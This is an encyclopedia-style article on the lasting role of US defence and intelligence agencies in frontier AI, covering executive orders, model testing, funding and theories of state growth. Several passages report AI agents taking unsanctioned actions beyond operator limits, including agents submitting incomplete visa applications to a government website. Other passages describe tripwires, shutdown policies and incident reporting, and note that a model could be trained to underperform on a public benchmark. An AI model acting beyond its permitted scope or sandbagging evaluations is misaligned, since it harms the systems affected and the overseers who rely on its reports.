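# Standing military and intelligence involvement in frontier AI development

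## What standing involvement means

Standing military and intelligence involvement in frontier AI development is the lasting participation of defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence services in how companies build, test, protect and release the most capable AI models. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time, so a model that qualified two years ago usually no longer does. These models are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a letter, translate an intercepted message, write software or look for security flaws in it. Only a handful of companies can afford the data centres full of specialised chips needed to train one. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. All five, together with the chip designer Nvidia, met administration officials in December 2026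 to discuss safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Defence and intelligence bodies ("security agencies" here) did not build any of these models. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the consequences by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the American state as one of the largest customers of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Most arguments about a permanent role for security agencies start from this dependence.

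### Why security agencies care

Cyber attack is the most immediate reason for standing involvement. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or intruders exploit them, and the two abilities are hard to separate. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which uses cyber capability to decide which models get special government attention. Semafor's *View* argues that the practical value of seeing such models early is a head start, in attack as much as in defence.

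For 2027, the Defense Department requested nearly $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office for drones and AI-enabled weaponry that began late in 2025 with $225 million, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. That figure is a poor measure of interest in frontier AI, because many drones run on small, specialised software and don't need a general-purpose model. It does show how quickly the department's funding requests can grow once it decides that autonomy matters.

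Intelligence analysis attracts less attention and may suit the technology better. Intelligence services collect far more recordings, images and documents than their analysts can review. A model that translates, searches and summarises can get through more of them, but its mistakes may end up in the finished report. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), directing the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

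The last worry is theft. A thief who breaks into a company's computers can take a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and run the model without paying to train it. Without breaking in, a rival can also put huge numbers of questions to the model and train a cheaper one on the answers, a technique called distillation. Nguyen lists joint work against hostile distillation among the things the government offers companies in return for cooperation.

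### The main American bodies

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, runs the armed forces on a yearly budget of about a trillion dollars. Within it sits the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own codes and most sensitive networks. The director of national intelligence coordinates the work of all the US intelligence agencies and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence; Jay Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, has held the post since August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

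The fourth body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is civilian. It tests AI models for the Commerce Department and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory. It has ties to the other three bodies because the Commerce Department assigns it to develop and run evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

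Recent American documents may use "Super Intelligence" where older ones used "artificial intelligence", because Trump has ordered the executive branch to change the term. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* describes Marine Corps guidance under which the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

### Five roles

An agency can deal with a frontier AI company in five capacities, and a reason to expect one to last may not apply to the others.

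The simplest form of standing involvement is being a customer. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the Defense Department's announcement on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT and Grok would join Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal portal for AI tools. A customer can press for contract terms, and it can leave one supplier while still buying from others. Less than two weeks later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plan to stop using Anthropic for classified work.

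An evaluator measures what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) explains that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. They do this because a tester learns little about whether a model can fulfill a dangerous request if the model refuses it.

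As a protector, an agency helps a company keep spies and thieves out. Under NSPM-11, the NSA's AI Security Center is to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, along with the defence and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support as possible forms of this help. Companies have an obvious interest in accepting the help, so this is the least contentious of the five roles, but it also gives the agency a close view of how a company works.

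A gatekeeper decides whether, when or to whom a company may release a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts how the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department normally handles export controls on commercial technology, so the state can act as gatekeeper without a security agency making the decision.

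Most of the confusion is about the line between evaluator and gatekeeper. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bars anyone from reading its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence. A company may refuse to give the government early access, but it cannot refuse the label "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director applies on the basis of a classified test. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the developer can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result. Koopman is right that the label is compulsory. But the label blocks nothing by itself, so whether the NSA becomes a gatekeeper depends on what other officials do to a company whose model carries it.

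Finally, an agency can fund AI development by paying for research and computing power before there is a product to buy, or it can train models itself. The Defense Department's "AI Arsenal" initiative, a request for $29.5 billion in the 2027 budget for secure data centres and supercomputers, is a step in this direction. An official described it as "government-owned AI infrastructure" (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). Owning the computers would remove one obstacle to building a frontier model, but the government would still need researchers, data and years of accumulated technique.

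### Five markers of a standing institution

Any of these roles can take the form of an episodic project, which its founders set up for one goal or one emergency and expect to end. It can also become a standing institution, with five markers:

- a legal charter, meaning a statute or order that names the body and sets out its powers;
- its own budget line, meaning money that the legislature votes for that purpose year after year;
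- career staff, who can spend a working life there, as against experts on loan;
- routine duties, which recur whether or not there is an emergency;
- survival of a change of government, or of the crisis that led to its founding.

An observer can check the first four markers in an institution's early years, but has to wait to see whether the institution survives. The first four are useful largely because they give some early signs of whether it will. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, is near the temporary end of the scale, and the NSA is near the standing end.

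| Marker | Manhattan Project (1942–1947) | NSA (since 1952) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal charter | An Army engineer district under wartime orders, with no statute of its own | A presidential memorandum, with later orders and statutes |
| Own budget line | None; the Army hid the cost under general headings | Yearly money from Congress, in a classified amount |
| Career staff | Officers on wartime postings, contractors, scientists on leave from universities | A permanent civilian and military workforce |
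| Routine duties | One goal, the bomb | Daily interception of foreign signals and protection of government codes |
| Survival | The Army handed over to a new civilian commission at the start of 1947 | Outlasted the Korean War, the Cold War and every change of president since Truman |

The Manhattan Project meets none of the markers of standing involvement, yet American work on nuclear weapons continued under the Atomic Energy Commission. A role can continue after the office that first held it closes, so the markers have to be applied to the work as well as to the office.

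AI bodies are harder to place because most of them have some of the markers in a weak form. Their charters, for example, vary widely in strength. Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but repealing a statute would have taken a vote of Congress. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 differ in the same way. *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September Trump floated a force that he likened to the Space Force, a branch of the armed services that Congress established by law in 2019. In early October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes as a task force. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's part in it. A later president could end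 a task force by signing an order, but would need Congress to abolish a service branch.

Funding is a stricter test of standing involvement than titles. Trump made Executive Order 14409 subject to whatever funds Congress had already provided. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for the new duties, and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 money for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse it was supposed to help set up. Even very large sums can be a weak marker if they come only once. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the administration's request for government-owned AI infrastructure at $46 billion. The administration sought the money through reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending package by simple majority. The Defense Department argued that this route suited large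 one-time investments. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests, including money for autonomous systems, into the ordinary yearly bill. They wrote in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that lasting progress would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". A single appropriation can buy the chips for a data centre, but electricity, repairs and operators need funding every year after that.

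Announcements make it easy to overrate an agency's staff and duties. CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across the government take part in its tests through an interagency task force. This is a sensible way to find scarce expertise, but evaluators on loan can return to their own agencies. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations look more like routine work. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), and testing every new model would also be a standing task for as long as companies keep releasing them. But in August 2026 this was something the agency wanted, not something it had. Its deputy director spoke that month about the new voluntary testing programme and did not name the companies taking part.

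Judging whether involvement has survived also takes care, because governments often rename what they inherit. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under a Biden order that Trump later rescinded. MeriTalk reported that the office was renamed but stayed in the standards laboratory. Its purpose also shifted, from making AI safe in a broad sense towards national security. The Defense Department's own AI office, which dates from December 2021, changed less when it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and the department promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official and the other contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, likewise finds more continuity than change between Biden's national security memorandum on AI and its replacement under Trump.

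### Three separate questions

Writers on this subject often conflate the questions of whether security agencies will stay involved, whether they should, and how anyone should supervise them. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, touches on all three within a few paragraphs. She accepts that a security review of frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that the government keeps its criteria secret. She also warns that a process resting on White House discretion could become a permanent structure without the public having any say. The warning is a forecast, and the history of earlier agencies and their budgets is relevant to it. Her acceptance of review is a value judgement, which someone could share while preferring that a civilian office do the work. Her objection to secrecy would apply even if the arrangement lasted only two years.

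Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence legislation, and to fund staff, computing power and independent evaluation. He proposes this as a way to set limits, which he thinks the executive should not do alone. The legislation would also give the agencies' role a statutory charter and regular funding, both of which make an institution harder to close. People who want the agencies out of frontier AI might therefore oppose it, while those who expect the agencies to stay regardless have reason to want the limits in law early.

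## What US security agencies do in frontier AI today

US security agencies deal with frontier AI companies mainly under two documents that President Trump signed in the first week of June 2026 and contracts that the Defense Department began signing about a year earlier. Congress has added a few provisions of its own.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of October 2024, came before all of these. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists it under *National Security Memorandum on AI* as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector. Biden used the memorandum to make the AI Safety Institute, the civilian office that later became CAISI, the companies' main contact for voluntary testing of new models. He also directed the NSA to develop a way to test quickly and secretly how useful models are for cyber attacks. The NSA therefore had a version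 of its present testing job before Trump returned to office.

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, though the department can spend much less. Even the full $800 million would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the department's yearly budget. The number of suppliers had grown by May 2026, when the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the second of the June documents.

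The June documents followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that the company at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that announcement as the trigger for the first document, Executive Order 14409.

### Executive Order 14409

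Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gave three officials 60 days to build a testing arrangement: the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. They had to consult the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, CAISI's parent, but it did not share the lead. The text in the Federal Register lays out a process with five steps:

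1. The officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA.
4. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
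5. The developer and the government together pick the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

If the benchmark were public, a company could train its model to do badly on the tasks, and foreign intelligence services could learn which techniques the NSA considers dangerous. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the threshold is sensible. A developer may not even see its own result, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate". As is usual for such orders, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that disputed the label would have to base its challenge on some other law.

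Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the day the company plans to give the model to its other trusted partners, not from the later public release, as news reports often suggest. If a company planned to give a new model to some banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The order does not specify how long the banks and power companies would then have the model before everyone else, and that period could be longer than 30 days.

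Early access helps partners defend themselves. A bank, for example, can use a strong model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals get the same tool. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where government and industry are to coordinate their scanning for software flaws, confirm the ones they find and decide which to patch first. The NSA has only an advisory role in the clearinghouse.

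The Congressional Research Service said the arrangement could fall short if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. If it succeeds, the government would hold sensitive details of many companies' models, making it a better target for spies. Companies that cooperate may also face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

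The order bars mandatory licensing, but an article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required a licence anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support such a requirement and Congress had not passed a new one. According to the article, courts would have stopped the attempt at once.

The government can also influence model releases through informal requests, without formal licences. On 26 June, while officials were still designing the framework, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen the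 Commerce Department use export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use.

OpenAI's statement is strong evidence of the request and the delay. The think tank's account of the motive for the request is a plausible inference. OpenAI named only "the U.S. government", so the request could have come from the White House or the Commerce Department as easily as from the NSA. The episode is therefore better evidence that the government has begun to act as a gatekeeper than that a security agency has.

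### The unpublished framework

At the start of August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting about the framework had agreed to it, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The Next Web noted that the framework, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds, is not classified, but the public could not read any of them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

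Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people familiar with the White House briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and said the framework didn't clearly define either of the last two terms. This description is looser than the order's, which refers only to cyber capabilities. Officials can check a cyber score against a threshold, but "national security risks" could include biological weapons or almost anything else that concerns them.

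The same people said that the framework leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. The NSA can test an open model without its developer's permission, but it has no promise of early access. If an open model matched the best closed ones at hacking, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day.

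The framework would limit which government employees can use a closed model during the 30 days. Agencies would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who had access. Companies have reason to want such rules, because an unreleased model is among the most valuable things they own. Various officials would carry out the review with no single office in charge, so the NSA's director would apply the label but not control everything that follows from it.

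Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. Companies reveal less about unfinished work this way, but evaluators have less time to ask for changes. The timing also keeps the government's role in development small, because an agency that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can warn about it or help defenders prepare, but has not influenced how the company trained it.

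CAISI, the civilian evaluator, may also be telling the public less. On 26 June 2026, Senator Budd asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). His letter relies on those reports and does not confirm the instructions, but it shows that members of Congress had begun to notice the problem.

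By late August the framework formally existed, but it was less clear whether it was operating. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked that month for access to all models. DiMolfetta pointed out that Kosiba's remarks did not show that the early-access programme was fully working, or that any company had yet supplied a model through it.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, deals mostly with what the agencies buy and use, while the executive order deals mostly with models that companies are about to release. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House justified the change by saying that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Most of the new tasks were due within 90 or 120 days, by 3 September or 3 October.

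The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the agencies to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The aim is to close the gap between what the public can use and what intelligence and defence staff can use. Having several suppliers would also make losing access to one model less disruptive, although one company's model is not a perfect substitute for another's. During the summer, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of the company's export-control dispute with the administration. The memorandum's no-disable clause would also protect access by contractually barring suppliers from switching off or altering a system in use.

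A second group of tasks is meant to protect the companies themselves, through the NSA's AI Security Center. Besides providing threat intelligence, joint testing and technical support, the agencies may help "willing" companies vet their employees and may support security research that the private sector could not do alone. Vetting would involve the government most deeply in a company, since it could influence whom the company trusts with its most sensitive work. Threat intelligence is easier to provide. On 8 September the NSA (2026) and other bodies publicly warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American frontier models. The warning fits the memorandum's aims, but an agency can issue one without any partnership inside a company.

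The memorandum also calls for an AI test range for national security uses, like the ranges where armed forces test weapons. Officials had 90 days to write a roadmap for advanced computing that should include the range and new high-security data centres. The roadmap costs little, but building the range depends on money from Congress. The agencies may also develop their own AI where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, so the government's role in building models could grow.

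To give the agencies more expertise, Trump ordered an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside the government who would help when needed. The government's personnel office had 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, so it could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone. Even a full reserve would give the agencies experts on call rather than career staff, though the agencies have separate instructions to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists.

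The annual reviews look less interesting but may last longer. The Defense Department must update its directive on autonomous weapons and then review it every year, and the heads of all the agencies concerned must do the same with their AI guidance. This duty recurs whether or not there is an emergency, and each review gives some official a reason to keep a small AI policy staff. A later president could cancel the duty along with the memorandum, as Trump cancelled NSM-25.

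A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due on 3 September, and its secrecy limits what outside readers can conclude from the public text. The memorandum commits agencies not to use AI for unlawful surveillance, for example, but readers cannot see which practices the annex permits or how it interprets that commitment.

### How the agencies use the models

DiMolfetta explains that "access" can mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy inside a government network, or receive a model for security testing. Kosiba did not say which he meant. The type of access matters a good deal for how much the agency depends on the company, because a company can cut off a service it runs but would find it much harder to take back a copy on a government network.

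DiMolfetta recounts New York Times reporting that the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos under an exception to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. Current and former officials said the agency used the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency was therefore using Mythos while also judging whether models like it are dangerous. Kosiba said people would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. In September, Defense One (2026) predicted that AI systems would be everywhere in the daily work of spy offices.

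The Defense Department's GenAI.mil is the clearest case of widespread use. The department opened the portal to its staff in December 2025 with only Gemini and later decided to add ChatGPT and Grok, which is the most visible example of multi-vendor buying. The department can add or drop suppliers while staff keep using the same portal, so the service does not depend on any one company.

Until October, the protector and evaluator roles had produced less public work. On 16 October, the NSA, CISA and NIST published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives new names for the two specialist offices behind the practices. CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards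 for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's contribution came from a "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the AI Security Center renamed.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the agencies' practices for what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and so breaks the limits its operator has set. The agencies advise operators to let an agent reach only the systems it needs, place digital tripwires that reveal when it has left its permitted area, and have a policy for shutting it down. After an incident, operators should restart work only when senior managers are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also ask companies to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to the two offices.

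That last request could give the NSA continuing work. Unlike publishing guidance, which is a single task, it requires somebody to read incident reports as they arrive, compare them and warn other companies. Whether this becomes routine depends on how many companies send reports when the law does not require them to.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, has the most prominent leader and the shortest deadline. He announced it on 4 October 2026 with Jay Clayton as chair, and its 120-day deadline is 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs from the reported charter: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law; the Defense Department's under secretary for research; and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President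 JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Although an intelligence official leads it, the Force is closer to a committee of the whole administration than to an intelligence agency.

According to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting in mid-October and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The report to Trump must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. Fortune reports that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as the AI companies.

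Incident reporting soon became the Super Intelligence Force's main theme. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning to the companies: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The next day Clayton said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He had in mind a recent case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had told the company to help repair the affected systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting for this reason.

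The Force has less power than the comparison with a police officer suggests. Its formal job is to recommend, and so far it has worked through voluntary commitments. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety in September. According to CNA, they agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January minimum standards for internal controls would be in place, and the companies would aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The Force's report is due on 1 February, so it can record which companies met the deadlines, but it will be too early to judge whether the controls work.

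Other parts of the government have started to organise themselves around the Force. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It will also coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, work the department would still have if the Force closed in February.

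Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. She is right on the legal point, and Clayton's examples support her. He has cited the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, both of which rest on statutes Congress passed decades ago.

### What Congress has put into law

The AI Security Center is more firmly established than anything Trump created in 2026. The NSA set it up in 2023, under Biden, and Congress later wrote it into statute. It continued after the change of administration in January 2025, and NSPM-11 then gave it more duties.

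In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Defense Department to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under a provision that expires on 31 December 2027, more than a year before the next presidential inauguration. The committee is to study AI more advanced than any that existed when the act passed, including artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most intellectual work. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Congress passes a defence act nearly every year and could easily use one to extend the committee, but the provision will lapse unless Congress acts.

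Funding for the wider effort depends on the fiscal 2027 bills. If Senate appropriators succeed in moving defence AI spending from the one-time package to the annual bill, the programmes will have a place in the regular budget, which officials can use to argue for renewal. The testing framework would still have no statute or dedicated appropriation.

Congress has several testing proposals to choose from. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft on security testing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress points to two more recent proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and wants any power to restrict a model to come with disclosure and access to the courts. Such a law could make the NSA's present role permanent or assign the work to a civilian office.

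### The arrangements against the five markers

The table scores each arrangement as of early December 2026. "Partly" means a marker exists in a weak form, such as a charter that a president can revoke alone. The AI Security Center comes closest to a standing institution, although the Force gets much more attention. The executive order's framework is the hardest to score because its duties would recur with every powerful new model, but there is little public evidence that they have begun.

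| Arrangement | Legal charter | Own budget line | Career staff | Routine duties | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center | Yes: statute | Unclear: the NSA's budget is secret | Yes: NSA staff | Yes: security guidance and work with industry | Yes: one change of president |
| Company agreements and GenAI.mil | Partly: contracts and department policy | Unclear: ceilings do not guarantee yearly money | Partly: department staff and contractors | Yes: everyday use | Untested: the portal opened in December 2025 |
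| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | Partly: a president can revoke it | No: it relies on existing funds | Partly: staff of the NSA and other agencies | Partly: recurring by design, regular operation unconfirmed | Untested |
| Duties under NSPM-11 | Partly: a president can revoke it | No: subject to available funds | Partly: agency staff and a planned outside reserve | Yes: annual policy reviews | Untested: NSM-25 lasted 19 months |
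| AI Futures Steering Committee | Yes: statute with an end date | Unclear | No: officials with other jobs | Partly: policy work for a limited period | Expires on 31 December 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Partly: a task force charter without a statute | Unclear | No: officials with other jobs | No: one report, plus talks with companies | Untested: report due 1 February 2027 |

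## The case that the role will become permanent

A president could end most of the arrangements Trump made in 2026 with a signature. People who expect the security agencies to stay involved anyway draw on the older ideas that a state rarely gives back everything it takes on in an emergency, and that some emergencies continue because the danger remains.

### The ratchet effect

In 1987 the economist Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan*, argued that a series of national crises had worn down the old barriers to the growth of American government, and that each crisis left something behind. He called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns forward but not back. The image is a little too strong, since he accepts that government does shrink after a crisis. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divides each episode into five phases:

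1. Normal times: government grows slowly, because most proposals have opponents strong enough to block them.
2. Expansion: a crisis breaks the deadlock, and officials gain powers, money and staff.
3. Maturity: the emergency programmes settle in, and their managers defend and enlarge them.
4. Retrenchment: the crisis passes, and government gives up part of what it gained.
5. Normal times again: growth resumes, but from a higher level.

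A crisis has a ratchet effect if it leaves government larger than it would have been without the crisis. Suppose an office of 100 people would normally grow by 2 per cent a year, reaching about 110 after five years. If a crisis takes it to 300 and it then shrinks to 150 by the end of those five years, there has been a ratchet effect, even though half the peak staff have left. If it shrinks to 110, the crisis has had no lasting effect on its size.

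Headcount is only a proxy here, because the ratchet also concerns the reach of government authority. The theory is meant to explain growth in that reach, such as an agency gaining a say over when a company may release a model. Buying twice as many AI subscriptions makes an agency bigger without extending its authority.

Officials gain new powers easily in a crisis because the public wants them to "do something" and few people have a definite idea of what. Officials then turn to plans they already have. Higgs cites the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 security law that consisted mostly of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted. The frontier testing arrangement of 2026 partly fits this pattern because, when Mythos alarmed officials, they could build on the cyber tests that Biden had already ordered.

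Economists who use the ratchet effect also explain why governments in an emergency so often make demands on private citizens instead of buying from them. Voters notice a tax bill more readily than a conscript's lost wages, which appear in no budget. Early access to AI models is similar, because the government pays little for it while the developer bears the delay and the risk of a leak. The testing arrangement may be easier to keep because it has no dedicated appropriation, although that also looks like a weakness.

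New staff and new clients then resist cutbacks. Higgs uses the political science term "iron triangle" for an alliance of the congressional committees that fund a programme, the agency that runs it and the businesses that profit from it. All three lose if the programme closes, and people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it. In frontier AI, the businesses could include model developers, cloud providers and builders of secure data centres.

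A threatened agency can also find a new purpose. The War Finance Corporation directed capital to essential industries during the First World War. After the armistice, its managers turned to financing American exports to Europe. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, which built merchant ships for the war, became a government shipping line. CAISI's change of purpose under Trump is a mild example.

Changed expectations are harder to observe, but Higgs gives them the most weight. He remembers that the young men he knew in the 1950s thought of conscription much like being hit by a drunk driver, as something bad that sometimes happened. They didn't protest, although Americans a generation earlier had grown up without a draft. An engineer who joins an AI company in 2027 may likewise never have seen a major model launch without government testers.

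Higgs ranks gains by how well they last, from weakest to strongest: new personnel, new policies, new agencies, new statutes and new court decisions. An office can move up this ranking quickly. President Nixon created the Federal Energy Office by executive order during the oil crisis of 1973. It gained a statutory basis as the Federal Energy Administration in 1974 and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The testing arrangement under Executive Order 14409 has about the same legal standing as the energy office had in 1973. The NSA's AI Security Center ranks higher because it already has a statute.

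### The garrison state

The ratchet begins with a crisis that eventually passes. In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell considered what would happen if the danger persisted. He described a possible world in which "specialists on violence" had replaced businessmen as the most powerful group in society.

Lasswell's argument starts from bomber aircraft, which had put civilians at home in as much danger as soldiers at the front. He called this change the "socialization of danger". Once everyone is a target, leaders can keep a whole population afraid, and they have a reason to judge factories, research and public morale by how much they add to fighting strength. In his argument, fear of attack is enough to produce this effect, even without continuous fighting. He returned to the theme in a later essay, "The Universal Peril: Perpetual Crisis and the Garrison-Prison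 State".

Similarly, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service can launch a cyber attack on a rural hospital or a community bank without confronting the military. If every organisation with a computer needs protection, it becomes hard to say where national defence ends.

Much of the rest of Lasswell's 1941 forecast doesn't match the United States of 2026. He expected a garrison state to abolish legislatures, suppress rival parties and force people to work. He also thought officers would learn the skills of civilian managers, whereas in frontier AI the agencies depend on the companies' skills. He called his forecast probable but "not inevitable", and he did not count temporary military authority in an emergency as a garrison state, because it lacked permanence and public acceptance. The forecast is less useful here than the mechanism behind it, in which a lasting danger to everyone can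 support institutions that a short war could not.

### Soft nationalization

Since 2024, some AI policy researchers have used "soft nationalization" to mean gradual state control of AI companies through many separate policy tools, without state ownership. They expect American officials to adopt more of these tools as security worries grow, until regulation becomes control without any official needing to decide on a takeover. They list thirteen sets of tools in four areas, with each set ranging from light to heavy.

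| Area | Light version | Heavy version | Nearest American step by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring and inspections | Government-appointed directors and executives | Voluntary early access to new models |
| Development, customers and release | Reports on large training runs and major customers | Licences, or a ban on some research | Nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under export controls |
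| Security | Incident reports and required cyber defences | Compulsory security clearances and classified research | Voluntary incident reports and optional help with vetting staff |
| Ownership and profit | A minority shareholding | Purchase of the whole company | Trump's expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies |

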